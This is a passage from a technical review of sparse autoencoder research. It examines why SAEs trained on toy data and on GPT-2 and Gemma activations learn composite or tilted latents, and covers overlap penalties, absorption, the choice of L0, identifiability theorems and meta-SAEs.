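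### Why a penalty on overlap did not help

Anders and colleagues also tested Till's suggestion of penalising overlap between decoder directions, measured by cosine similarity. They added the average similarity over pairs of latents to the loss, then tried the average absolute similarity instead, but neither penalty helped.

In this network, no penalty on the angles between latents could have distinguished the two dictionaries, because rotating all four latents by 45 degrees leaves every angle between them unchanged.

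The version that kept the sign of the cosine is weaker still. For four directions of length one, the sum over all pairs is

$$\sum_{i<j} d_i \cdot d_j = \frac{\lVert d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4 \rVert^2 - 4}{2}$$

The penalty is lowest when the directions add up to zero. Any two pairs of opposite directions meet that condition, whatever the angle between the pairs, so the penalty doesn't favour right angles. The SAEs trained with it learned the same diagonals as before.

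With absolute values, some SAEs got worse because two latents collapsed onto the same direction. Suppose two latents point north, one east and one west, leaving the south uncovered. The absolute cosines between one of the north latents and the other three add up to 1. To reach the south, that latent has to rotate through the north-east or north-west, where the sum is 2.12. At the south, the sum is 1 again, because opposite directions have the same absolute cosine as identical ones. The penalty therefore hinders the move to a better dictionary and is no lower afterwards.

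We can't infer much from this result about the penalty in larger dictionaries, as Anders and colleagues cautioned. In Till's example, the dictionary has latents for feature 1, feature 2 and the pair, and the pair latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the others. A penalty on overlap would at least discourage that dictionary. A reader of *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* had tried a similar penalty on an SAE with 8,192 latents, trained on a one-layer model. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, at nearly the same L0. So the penalty may not hurt reconstruction much, but this quick test didn't establish whether it removed any composites.

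### Were the pairs a wrong answer?

Shehper, one of the readers, thought the SAEs had succeeded. A plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular directions, and an SAE trained on the activations has no access to the pair that the experimenters started from, so we should not expect it to recover that pair. It had found four directions in two opposite pairs, which is as much structure as the original features had.

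This objection is correct for the data with equal strengths. Exactly the same activations could come from four features that point along the diagonals and occur one at a time, so the activations give no reason to prefer "blue" and "square" over "blue square".

The objection is too strong when the strengths are independent. Shehper suggested plotting the activations to confirm that they don't depend on a choice of directions, but the plot would be a filled square with sides parallel to the colour and shape axes, so it would show the features' orientation. Independent component analysis, an older method that looks for directions along which the data vary independently, could recover those axes from the square. When features also occur alone, many points lie exactly on the axes, which makes them even easier to find. An L1 penalty may still not use this information.

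Another reader argued that both of the datasets without single features favour the diagonals. With equal strengths, every activation lies on a diagonal, so one latent can reconstruct it at a lower L1 than two, which is the saving described in the previous section. The reader also said that the diagonals are the data's principal components, the directions of greatest variance, and that this explains the result for independent strengths too. That is wrong, because over all four combinations both datasets have a variance of 1/3 in every direction. The diagonals stand out only within one quadrant, where the average blue square, for example, lies to the north-east.

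Anders agreed that the true features of the equal-strength dataset were not the ones the post had claimed, and regretted not starting with independent strengths. After a month of further attempts, Anders doubted that two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the problem.

Shehper suggested that a rotated dictionary might be acceptable as long as it represents every direction. Anders replied that learning a different set of directions would be a problem in a language model. In the toy network, one can recover blue by averaging "blue and square" with "blue and circle", because square and circle are opposite and cancel. Anders expected language models to be messier. Given a latent for "the" in each of contexts A, B and C, it isn't clear how to recover a separate feature for "the", if the network has one.

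Shehper had also pointed out that Till's worry was about features that go missing altogether. None had gone missing here, which Anders found promising. Till replied that we should expect missing features only when some are much rarer than others. All four features in this experiment were equally common, and the dictionary had room for all of them, so the experiment didn't test that part of Till's argument.

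### What each dictionary costs

When the strengths are independent, it isn't obvious that composites reduce the L1 penalty. Suppose each dictionary has four latents and reconstructs every activation exactly, and the penalty doesn't shrink activations. For a blue square with strengths $a$ and $b$, the factored dictionary has an L1 of $a + b$, which averages 1.

In the composite dictionary, the north-east latent has an activation of $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. Unless the strengths happen to be equal, this leaves an error, and a second latent has to correct it with an activation of $|a-b|/\sqrt{2}$. The total is

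$$\frac{a + b + |a - b|}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,\max(a, b)$$

When the two strengths are independent, the larger averages 2/3, so the composite dictionary's L1 averages 0.943. This is only 6% lower than the factored dictionary's L1, compared with 29% lower when the strengths are equal.

A feature that occurs alone reverses the comparison. At strength $a$ it costs $a$ in the factored dictionary and $\sqrt{2}\,a$ in the composite one, for averages of 0.5 and 0.707. If a share $q$ of the inputs has one feature alone, the average costs are

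$$\text{factored: } 1 - 0.5q \qquad\qquad \text{composite: } 0.943 - 0.236q$$

The factored dictionary becomes cheaper once $q$ exceeds about 0.22.

| Data | Factored L1 | Composite L1 | What the SAEs learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape, equal strengths | 1 | 0.71 | mostly composites, often not exactly diagonal |
| Colour and shape, independent strengths | 1 | 0.94 | composites at nearly every setting |
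| One feature alone on 50% of inputs | 0.75 | 0.82 | true features more often, but not reliably |
| One feature alone on 75% of inputs | 0.63 | 0.77 | true features more often, but not reliably |

The second latent also makes it less clear what "composite" means. With exact reconstruction, the north-east latent fires on every blue square, but also on half of the blue circles (those where blue is stronger than circle) and half of the red squares. It therefore doesn't detect the conjunction "blue and square", even though it has that direction. The composite dictionary also doesn't reduce the number of active latents. Both dictionaries use two latents for almost every object with a colour and a shape, and for a feature that occurs alone, the factored dictionary uses one while the composite dictionary uses two. So in this dataset the preference for diagonals comes from L1, not L0, at least while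 reconstruction is exact. An SAE with some reconstruction error could drop the second latent and behave more like a conjunction detector. Anders and colleagues classified latents by their directions, which doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

### SAEs that missed their own optimum

When no feature occurs alone, the composite dictionary has the lower loss, so the SAEs that learned it were correctly minimizing the loss. At $q = 0.75$, the composite dictionary's L1 is 23% higher than the factored dictionary's. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't affect which dictionary has the lower loss as long as both reconstruct the data exactly. The composites that remained at $q = 0.75$ therefore suggest that training often failed to find the best dictionary, in addition to any problem with the loss itself.

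Till noticed a similar failure in the data with equal strengths. The loss there is lowest when the latents point exactly along the diagonals, whatever the value of $\lambda$, but few of the settings produced anything close to that. Till had argued that the loss rewards the wrong dictionary, but most of these SAEs didn't reach even that dictionary. Till suspected that they might be getting stuck in local minima because the network had so few dimensions and parameters. Anders didn't know the reason and called the setup "extremely pathological", but reported that larger dictionaries seemed to get stuck less often in preliminary tests.

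Oddly, the SAEs also found the diagonals more reliably when the saving was 6% than when it was 29%, which the size of the saving can't explain.

Older theory suggests where SAEs should get stuck. Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of $l_1$-minimization Dictionary Learning*, worked out when the true dictionary is a local minimum of L1, assuming exact reconstruction and normally distributed feature strengths. If the true directions are perpendicular, they form a local minimum whenever some inputs lack some of the features, but not when every feature is always active. Strengths can be negative in their model, so blue and red count as the two signs of one colour feature. In the data without single features, the signed colour and shape features are both always active, so the factored dictionary should not be a local minimum. Once some inputs have only a colour or only a shape, an SAE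 that reaches the factored dictionary should stay there.

We can check the composite dictionary in a similar way, by turning all four latents together. If they have turned by an angle $\theta$ from the true features, up to 45 degrees, the average L1 for independent strengths is

$$(1-q)\left(\cos\theta + \frac{\sin^2\theta}{3\cos\theta}\right) + \frac{q}{2}\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)$$

When $q$ is between 0.22 and 0.57, L1 is lower at the diagonals than at the angles just next to them, but higher than at the true directions, so an SAE could plausibly get stuck at the diagonals. Above 0.57, L1 falls steadily from the diagonals to the true directions. So at 75%, an SAE that had learned the composite dictionary could have reduced its L1 by rotating the dictionary toward the true directions.

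Something outside this calculation must therefore have kept the composites in place. Shrinkage is one candidate. In the loss that Anders and colleagues used, it lowers a lone latent's activation from the correct value of 1 to 0.85 at $\lambda = 0.3$ and to 0.5 at $\lambda = 1$. But they saw no consistent trend with $\lambda$, so shrinkage is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Another possibility is that the latents move separately and some stop firing. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-dimensional example of how training can get stuck this way. The example has two perpendicular features that never occur together, and an SAE with two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. One latent responds to both features and reconstructs each as half of the first plus half of the second, while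 the other latent never fires. The total error is 1, although a correct dictionary would have none. Small changes to only the encoder or only the decoder don't reduce this error.

Tang and colleagues prove that such traps are widespread, but their theory applies only roughly to this experiment. Their blended latent is an "or" latent, since its two features never occur together, and their analysis has no L1 penalty. Training also changes the encoder and decoder together, which can sometimes escape a trap that changing either one alone cannot.

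### What is special about two dimensions

The experiment shows that an SAE can learn blends of features even when it has enough latents for every feature and most inputs contain only one feature. But several properties of this network make blends unusually easy to learn.

With two features in each set, there are four features and four pairs, so a composite dictionary needs no more latents than one that encodes each feature separately. With ten colours and ten shapes, there would be 20 features but 100 pairs, each occurring on only 1% of inputs. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the true features in that case, except perhaps for pairs that nearly always occur together.

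The composite dictionary also relies on square and circle pointing in opposite directions, because it can reconstruct blue on its own only if they cancel. They wouldn't cancel if the network had four dimensions and gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. Leaving aside the decoder's offset, the best mixture of the "blue and square" and "blue and circle" latents would then miss a third of the squared length of a lone blue activation. Four composite latents would do badly on data where features often occur alone, and the reconstruction error would push training towards latents for individual features. The results at 75% may therefore overstate how persistent composites are in networks with more dimensions.

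Another commenter pointed to an earlier and larger toy experiment that had gone much better. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), researchers at the AI company Conjecture generated artificial activations from twice as many features as dimensions. Only a few features were active at a time, some were much more common than others, and their occurrences were correlated. SAEs with an L1 penalty recovered almost all of the features across a nearly tenfold range of penalty weights. They also did well with dictionaries one to eight times the number of features.

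This is good evidence that an L1 penalty doesn't always produce composites, even with correlated features. But Conjecture measured success by finding the most similar latent for each true feature and averaging the similarities. Anders pointed out that this average could hide a few features that rarely occur apart and share a latent. The commenter agreed that one would need to set the correlation for a chosen pair by hand and look at those two features separately. Later toy models, including those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, examine correlated features more directly.

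## When does a dictionary keep the parts separate?

In the two-dimensional experiment, blends were unusually easy to learn because opposite features could cancel. Most later toy models use 20 to 100 dimensions and give each feature its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. The experimenters choose how often features occur, how strongly they activate, and which ones occur together, then compare the learned decoder directions with those of the features they put in.

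### How often each part occurs alone

*A is for Absorption* includes a basic control in which features occur independently. Chanin and colleagues generated activations from four features, each with strength 1 when present. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. An SAE with four latents and a small L1 penalty recovered the four features, one per latent. They then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, still on 5% of inputs. The latent for feature 1 now pointed along the sum of features 0 and 1, and the latent for feature 0 stopped firing when both were present. The latents for features 2 and 3 didn't change.

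Joint occurrences alone can't explain the difference. In the independent version, feature 0 accompanies feature 1 a quarter of the time, and a latent for the pair would lower L1 on those inputs too. But feature 1 occurs without feature 0 the other 75% of the time, and a latent along the sum reconstructs those inputs badly. At best, it produces half of feature 1 and an equal amount of feature 0, which isn't in the input. Because activations can't be negative, another latent can subtract the excess feature 0 only if it points the opposite way, as some did in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*.

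The number of lone occurrences needed to keep the parts separate depends on the penalty. In a blog post from the same project, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, feature 1 occurs without feature 0 only 5% of the time. With a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.005, the latent for feature 1 activated at 0.93 when feature 1 was alone and at 1.07 when both features were present, which implies that its direction had tilted about 21° towards feature 0. The latent for feature 0 still fired on the pair, at 0.61. With a $\lambda$ of 0.02, the tilt reached the full 45°, and a single latent represented both features when they occurred together.

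The intermediate result fits the earlier argument that a small enough tilt always lowers the loss, although here the reduction comes from the L1 term rather than from reconstruction error. Lone occurrences therefore shrink the tilt but do not quite remove it. At the penalty used in the control, 0.00003, the remaining tilt would be far too small to see.

### Correlation

Correlation alone does little to make a dictionary merge features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues gave feature 2 a 20% chance of appearing when feature 1 was present and a 10% chance when it was absent. An SAE with two latents still recovered both features, and it did so again when they swapped the probabilities to make the correlation negative.

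An SAE with only one latent did mix the features, with a positive amount of feature 2 in the first case and a negative amount in the second. A strong enough L1 penalty removed the positive mixture, because a latent with a positive amount of feature 2 also fires when feature 2 occurs alone, which increases the penalty. It didn't remove the negative mixture, which never makes the latent fire more often. Correlation thus affects which features mix, and with which sign, once something else has made mixing worthwhile.

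### Varying strengths

A composite latent fixes the ratio between its parts, so we might expect features of varying strength to stay separate. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* tests this on a small scale. Feature 1 again occurred only with feature 0, but the strength of feature 0 varied around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

The SAE kept its latent for the pair and used the latent for feature 0 to correct it. When both features had strength 1, the pair latent had an activation of 1.37 and the latent for feature 0 had an activation of 0.20. The correction fell to 0.10 at a strength of 0.90 and to zero at 0.75. The latent for feature 0 can only add to the reconstruction, so the correction works in only one direction. The post calls this partial absorption. Anyone who checked only whether the latent for feature 0 fired would see it fire on some pairs and not on others, for no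 obvious reason.

### Width

A dictionary with spare latents can learn conjunctions of features even when the features are independent. In *Broken Latents*, chanind (David Chanin) and Till (2024) gave a dictionary eight latents for four independent features, each present on 20% of inputs with strength 1. Four latents matched the features, one was a duplicate, and two never fired. The last was a composite latent in the full sense, because it represented features 0 and 1 together and the separate latents for those features did not fire when it did. Those two features coincided by chance on 4% of inputs.

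All six pairs of features were equally common, so the duplicate and the two dead latents could probably have lowered the loss further by covering other pairs. Spare latents made composites possible, but the number of composites that training produced seems to have depended partly on luck.

The composite disappeared in a tied SAE, whose encoder and decoder must use the same weights. That SAE learned the four features and left its other four latents unused. Tying works against composites because they need inhibitory weights in the encoder, which the decoder would have to share. The latent for feature 0 would then subtract feature 1 whenever it fired.

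A shortage of latents doesn't necessarily cause mixing either. The same post describes SAEs with only five latents for 20 features. When the features were independent, both tied and untied SAEs recovered exactly the five that mattered most for reconstruction, measured by frequency times squared strength, and ignored the rest.

When chanind and Till made feature 12, which had no latent, occur whenever feature 5 or 7 did, a tied SAE mixed the features. The latents for 5 and 7 each picked up some of feature 12 and a negative amount of the other's feature, probably to avoid adding too much of feature 12 when 5 and 7 occurred together. When the companion was instead feature 6, the most important of all, the SAE covered features 5, 6 and 7 with two mixed latents, which freed a latent for feature 3. Merging thus made room for another feature, whereas Till had argued earlier that composites can push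 features out of a dictionary.

A standard SAE does not keep hierarchical features separate at any width. If the dictionary is too narrow for both features, it blends them in one latent, and if it is wide enough for both, it absorbs the general feature into the specific one. But if features are only correlated, a dictionary with one latent per feature can recover them.

### The target L0

Even a dictionary of the right width can go wrong if too few latents are active. This is the main finding of *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, ICML 2026). Its smaller toy model has five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so inputs contain two features on average. Feature 0 is positively correlated with the other four, which are otherwise uncorrelated.

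With an L0 of 2, a BatchTopK SAE recovered all five features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another SAE from the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. L0 can be fractional because BatchTopK counts active latents over a whole batch. The latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a component of feature 0, but not of the other three. When the correlations were negative, these components were negative too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that most topics in language are negatively correlated, so a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of "Harry Potter".

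In the model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, though many latents were still correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every latent.

At an L0 of 18, the true features can already reconstruct everything, so the pressure to mix features when there are too few slots can't explain this. Other dictionaries can also reconstruct everything, and BatchTopK has no penalty that would favour the true features.

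A further experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso supports this account. When they lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE still found the true features. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

The low-L0 result also undermines the standard practice of plotting SAEs' reconstruction quality against L0 and preferring whichever method reconstructs best. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the true dictionary. Researchers relying on such a plot would reject a method that found exactly the right features.

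### Finding the right L0 without knowing the features

In a language model nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a symptom of mixing that they could measure. Suppose an SAE has $h$ latents and a batch has $B$ inputs. For every input $x_i$ and every decoder direction $d_j$, they compute the projection

$$z_{ij} = (x_i - b_d) \cdot d_j$$

The score is the projection at position $nB$ when all $B \times h$ projections are sorted from largest to smallest. $n$ should be well above any plausible L0, and values up to about half of $h$ seem to work. With such an $n$, the score is roughly the projection of an input onto a latent that should be inactive.

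If each latent matches one feature and the features are perpendicular, that projection should be close to zero. If latents contain bits of many features, most inputs will overlap with them, and the score rises. In the 50-feature toy model, the score was lowest at an L0 of 11, the true value, for both $n = 12$ and $n = 18$. A simpler measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions, was also lowest there. Both measures assume that the features themselves hardly overlap. If a network gave related features similar directions, a correct dictionary would also score higher.

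They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and compared the score with sparse probing. A sparse probe is a classifier that may use only a few latents, for example 16, to detect a labelled property, and the benchmark has over 100 such tasks. In layer 12, the score for BatchTopK SAEs was lowest at an L0 of 200 to 250, and probing worked best in about the same range. Layer 5 was less clear because the score fell steeply until an L0 of about 200 and then stayed nearly flat. Its minimum was somewhere on the flat part, but probing worked best at the bend, so using the score to choose an L0 there takes some judgement. Most public SAEs they looked up had an L0 below 100, which would be too low by this standard.

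The two measures agree, which is encouraging, but other evidence from the same model points to lower L0 values. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues looked for latents that detect a word's first letter in Gemma 2 2B. They found the cleanest ones in SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the layers and 50 to 100 in the second, but cautioned against treating these values as optimal. There may be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents had become cleaner and others more mixed, and they suspect that the best threshold differs from latent to latent. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent, lost much less probing performance at high L0.

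### Conjunctions and tilts

Only some of these mixtures are composite latents. The extra latent in *Broken Latents* is one, because it fires only when both features are present and replaces their separate latents. The absorbing latent in the hierarchical toy model also fires only when both features are present, but feature 1 never occurs alone in that model, so a latent that detected only feature 1 would fire on the same inputs. Its decoder direction is the only evidence that it represents both features.

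A low L0 or a narrow dictionary mostly produces tilted latents. A latent for feature 1 with some of feature 0 in its direction fires on feature 1 whether or not feature 0 is present. When feature 0 is absent, the latent adds some of it to the reconstruction anyway. A negative mixture is even less like a conjunction, since it combines features that tend not to occur together.

Comparing the encoder with the decoder helps tell the two cases apart. Chanin and colleagues note in *Feature Hedging* that a tilted latent mixes features in much the same way in both. In absorption, the inhibitory weight that silences the general latent is only in the encoder, and the same should hold for the parts of a conjunction. The boundary isn't sharp, however, because when only one latent can be active, as in the 40/40 example from *Sparse but Wrong*, this limit can favour a full conjunction.

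### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

The toy models so far have few features and no superposition, apart from a handful of variants. Most also come from one small group of researchers, who have since built a larger test. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, others are weakly correlated, and an average input contains 34 features. The recommended SAEs have 4,096 latents, because language models probably also have more features than their dictionaries have latents.

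No type of SAE recovered the features well. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector, was about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the separate parts were available in the activations, but the SAEs failed to isolate them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied some conditions separately. Stronger correlations generally improved reconstruction and slightly lowered F1, as one would expect if latents mixed correlated features. The drop in F1 may have been small because hierarchy and superposition already caused most of the errors.

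Varying the strengths of the features had a larger effect. As the standard deviation of the strengths rose, decoder directions moved closer to the true features, but the latents became worse at detecting them. The better directions fit the two-dimensional experiment, where independent strengths revealed the orientation of the colour and shape axes. Detection gets worse because weak activations are hard to tell from interference.

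These scores don't show how many latents are conjunctions. The benchmark matches each latent to a single feature, so it counts a latent halfway between two features as a poor match for one of them.

### What the theorems assume

An older mathematical literature covers when sparse data determine their dictionary. A dictionary is identifiable if any other dictionary that explains the data under the same rules differs from it only in the order and scale of its entries. The usual rule is sparsity. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains that some rule is necessary because many different codes are consistent with the same activations.

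Sparsity alone isn't enough to keep the parts separate. *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAEs, describes two classical requirements. Features must occur in sufficiently diverse combinations, and the dictionary must satisfy a structural condition, such as linear independence of every small set of directions. Another structural condition is low mutual coherence, meaning no two directions have a large cosine similarity. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers know little about whether SAE dictionaries satisfy such conditions.

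These conditions, like those in the theorem of Peng and colleagues, leave out dictionaries with latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square", so the theorems can't rule out that an SAE will learn such a dictionary instead.

A result by Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, limits co-occurrence directly. It allows for superposition and an unknown number of features $n$. Each input may contain only a few features, each feature must be reasonably strong when present, and feature directions must be nearly perpendicular. In addition, for every pair of features $i$ and $j$,

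$$P(j \text{ present} \mid i \text{ present}) \ll \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Under these conditions the data determine the features, except that another dictionary may split a feature into several narrower ones. Chen and colleagues also used their own algorithm to train SAEs on 256 features in 48 dimensions. The share of features the algorithm recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%.

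Language would constantly break this condition. With a million features, the limit is 0.1%, so the condition would fail if even 1% of blue things were square. A hierarchy of features breaks it by the largest possible margin, because the general feature is present whenever the specific one is.

An SAE can still recover the features when this condition is broken. In the 50-feature model from *Sparse but Wrong*, the most common feature is present on 34.5% of inputs, so it must accompany many of the others about that often. That is above the 14% limit for 50 features, yet the SAE recovered them all at the right L0. Those features were perpendicular, while Chen and colleagues packed 256 features into 48 dimensions, which probably leaves less tolerance for co-occurrence.

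*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) better explains why SAEs can handle correlation but not hierarchy. It derives a condition that any dictionary must meet to be a local minimum of the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. Features meet this condition if, whenever one is absent, the others still reach the extremes of their usual ranges. Correlated features can do this as long as each is sometimes absent while the other is strong. Features in a hierarchy cannot, because a feature like "labrador" is always zero when "dog" is absent.

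A dictionary can meet the condition without being the best one. Dorrell also shows that with unlimited width, the dictionary with the lowest loss gives each distinct direction in the data its own latent, even if the features are independent. Four independent on-off features have 15 non-empty combinations, so that dictionary has 15 latents. The single pair latent in *Broken Latents* brought its dictionary slightly closer to this limit.

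Coloured shapes violate the assumption that each part sometimes occurs alone. Colour and shape can be statistically independent, but every blue object has some shape. Likewise, "the" never occurs outside some kind of text. Toy models with independent features, including the one that Bolik and colleagues used to study combined features, contain many inputs with just one feature. They show that SAEs can recover parts that sometimes appear alone, which is easier than recovering parts that never do.

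| Condition | What the toy SAEs learned | Kind of mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Parts often occur alone, one latent per feature | separate latents | none |
| One part occurs alone 5% of the time | separate firing with a low L1 penalty, one latent for the pair with a higher one | tilt, then conjunction |
| One part never occurs without the other | a latent for the pair, on which the general latent is silent | conjunction |
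| As above, but strengths vary a little | a latent for the pair, with a weak correction from the general latent | conjunction |
| Parts correlated, width and L0 both right | separate latents | none |
| More latents than features | separate latents and an occasional pair | conjunction |
| Too few latents, features independent | separate latents for the most important features | none |
| Too few latents, features correlated or in a hierarchy | latents with added or subtracted amounts of other features | mostly tilt |
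| L0 below the true value, features correlated | mixing in every latent of the larger toy model | mostly tilt |
| L0 above the true value | many correct latents and some mixed ones | no clear pattern |

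## Do dictionaries trained on language models contain composite latents?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so studies of real dictionaries usually compare one dictionary with another. Leask and colleagues did this by moving latents between dictionaries of different widths and by training a meta-SAE on the decoder directions of one dictionary.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a set that is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it includes every feature needed) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). A composite dictionary with one latent for each of the nine coloured shapes can be complete, but it isn't atomic, because each latent divides into a colour and a shape.

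### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The SAEs had between 768 and 98,304 latents and used the same sparsity penalty. The researchers also used two public SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope collection, trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

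Their first method, SAE stitching, adds a latent from a wider SAE to a narrower one and measures the change in squared error. Suppose the narrower SAE leaves an error vector $e$ on some input, and the new latent contributes $c$, its activation times its decoder direction. The squared error then changes by

$$\lVert c \rVert^2 - 2\, e \cdot c$$

Adding a new latent to a dictionary improves the reconstruction only if more than half of the latent's contribution was missing from it. Adding "blue square" to a dictionary that already reconstructs blue and square would make the reconstruction worse, because the stitched dictionary would represent both properties twice.

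Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classified them by decoder direction. They called a latent novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the narrower SAE was below a threshold, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. They chose thresholds of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after checking which latents tended to lower the error when added.

For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents has a latent for "make sure", whose nearest counterparts in the 768-latent SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. The narrower SAE's error was 0.59 higher when this latent was active than when it was inactive, while the wider SAE's error was 0.29 higher. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 counted as novel under the threshold, and adding them all to the narrower SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, so the narrower dictionary was incomplete.

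To determine which latents the reconstruction latents should replace, Leask and colleagues linked each one to every latent in the narrower SAE above the threshold, then swapped each connected group as a whole. The swaps almost always lowered L0. The main results show that they also reduced the error on average, but an appendix describes the error as generally rising. Both could be true if a few swaps reduced the error a lot.

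The lower L0 matters more for composites, because pure splitting doesn't explain it. If "blue" splits into "light blue" and "dark blue", one latent is active before the swap and one after it. L0 falls only if one latent replaces several (composition) or a general latent stops firing where a specific one fires (absorption).

### Latents with several parents

Some reconstruction latents were similar to more than one latent in the narrower SAE. Leask and colleagues took this as a sign that the wider SAE had composed or interpolated between them. They showed examples of such families but gave no count.

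A count based on a threshold of 0.7 would probably miss most composites. A latent halfway between two perpendicular parents has a similarity of 0.707 with each, just above the threshold. If one parent's part is even 3% stronger than the other's, the similarity with the weaker parent falls below 0.7 and the latent appears to have only one parent. An equal mixture of three perpendicular parents has a similarity of 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel. The families found at 0.7 therefore probably include many parents that already overlap. The Gemma threshold of 0.4 would detect both parents of a pair as long as neither part was more than about 2.3 times as strong as the other.

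Latents with matching directions also don't necessarily behave alike. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together, even when both SAEs reconstruct the data exactly. In practice, direction and behaviour may be more closely related. For the two narrowest GPT-2 SAEs, Leask and colleagues found a close relationship between them among latents with a decoder similarity above 0.5 ($R^2 = 0.87$).

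Decoder directions can distinguish composition from splitting in some cases where activation similarity can't. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if a latent splits into three equally active latents with the same direction, each has an activation similarity of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, with the original. A "blue square" latent that fires on a third of blue objects has the same activation similarity with "blue", but its decoder similarity is 0.71, compared with 1 for a purely split latent.

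### Training an SAE on decoder directions

The meta-SAE, their second method, doesn't require choosing a threshold for similarity between latents. It rebuilds each decoder direction of an ordinary SAE from a few meta-latents:

$$d_i \approx b + \sum_j g_j(d_i)\, m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the direction of meta-latent $j$, $g_j(d_i)$ is its activation on decoder direction $i$, and $b$ is an offset. For the nine coloured shapes, a meta-SAE with six meta-latents could rebuild every direction from one colour and one shape.

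Leask and colleagues trained a BatchTopK meta-SAE on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. This stage uses no text. Each latent supplies one training vector of 768 numbers, so a rare latent counts as much as a common one. The meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active per decoder direction, so each meta-latent contributes to about 85 directions on average. After 2,000 passes over this small dataset, the meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions.

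To find out what the meta-latents represented, they had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, describe the inputs that activated each ordinary latent. They then gave the model the descriptions and top examples for all the latents that used a given meta-latent, and had it describe what those latents had in common. The table gives three of the resulting decompositions.

| Latent | Meta-latents |
|---|---|
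| Albert Einstein | fame; science; astronomy and space; electricity; German; an initial capital E |
| Rugby | Ireland; sports; leagues and actions in sport; an initial R |
| Android operating system | cities in California; operating systems; mobile phones |

In one test, GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick that latent's own description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% by chance. The meta-latents therefore carry relevant information, but the test was fairly easy. The four wrong options described random latents, so knowing the general topic would often have been enough. The meta-latent descriptions were also based partly on examples from the latent being identified, though usually alongside many from other latents.

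Leask and colleagues then compared the meta-latents with ordinary latents and found that many closely matched one in the GPT-2 SAE with 3,072 latents, which was trained on the model's activations rather than on decoder directions. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from an SAE of similar size and retrained only the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction got only slightly worse. They concluded that latents in wide SAEs are compositions of latents in narrower ones.

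### What kind of composite is "Einstein"?

Unlike "blue square", "Einstein" is not fully determined by its parts. Any object that is blue and square is a blue square, but Max Planck was also a famous German scientist. A dictionary with latents only for fame, Germany and science could not distinguish the two, so it would need at least one more latent for Einstein in particular. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, treats the example as evidence of blending, but concedes that Einstein may still be a good use of a latent.

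The "Einstein" latent may have absorbed several general features at once. Being Einstein implies being German and a scientist, but not the reverse, and this kind of hierarchical relationship produces absorption. An initial capital E is also the kind of general feature that *A is for Absorption* found missing on particular words. Checking this would require testing whether the general latents for science or for the letter E fail to activate on Einstein's name, since the decoder directions can't settle it.

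Other meta-latents look more like associations than parts. Rugby is popular in Ireland and Google is based in California, but neither place is part of what the rugby or Google latent represents. A latent's direction can include such components because the topics often appear together in text, or because the network gives related topics similar directions.

### Could a meta-SAE decompose an ideal dictionary?

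When an early version of the meta-SAE work appeared online in 2024, a reader objected that one could train a smaller, lossy meta-SAE even on an ideal dictionary. For example, the factored dictionary has six perpendicular directions, none of them composite. A meta-SAE with three meta-latents can copy three of these directions and ignore the others, which is enough to explain half of the total squared length of all six. One of the researchers replied that an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating its latents, so a meta-SAE would find nothing.

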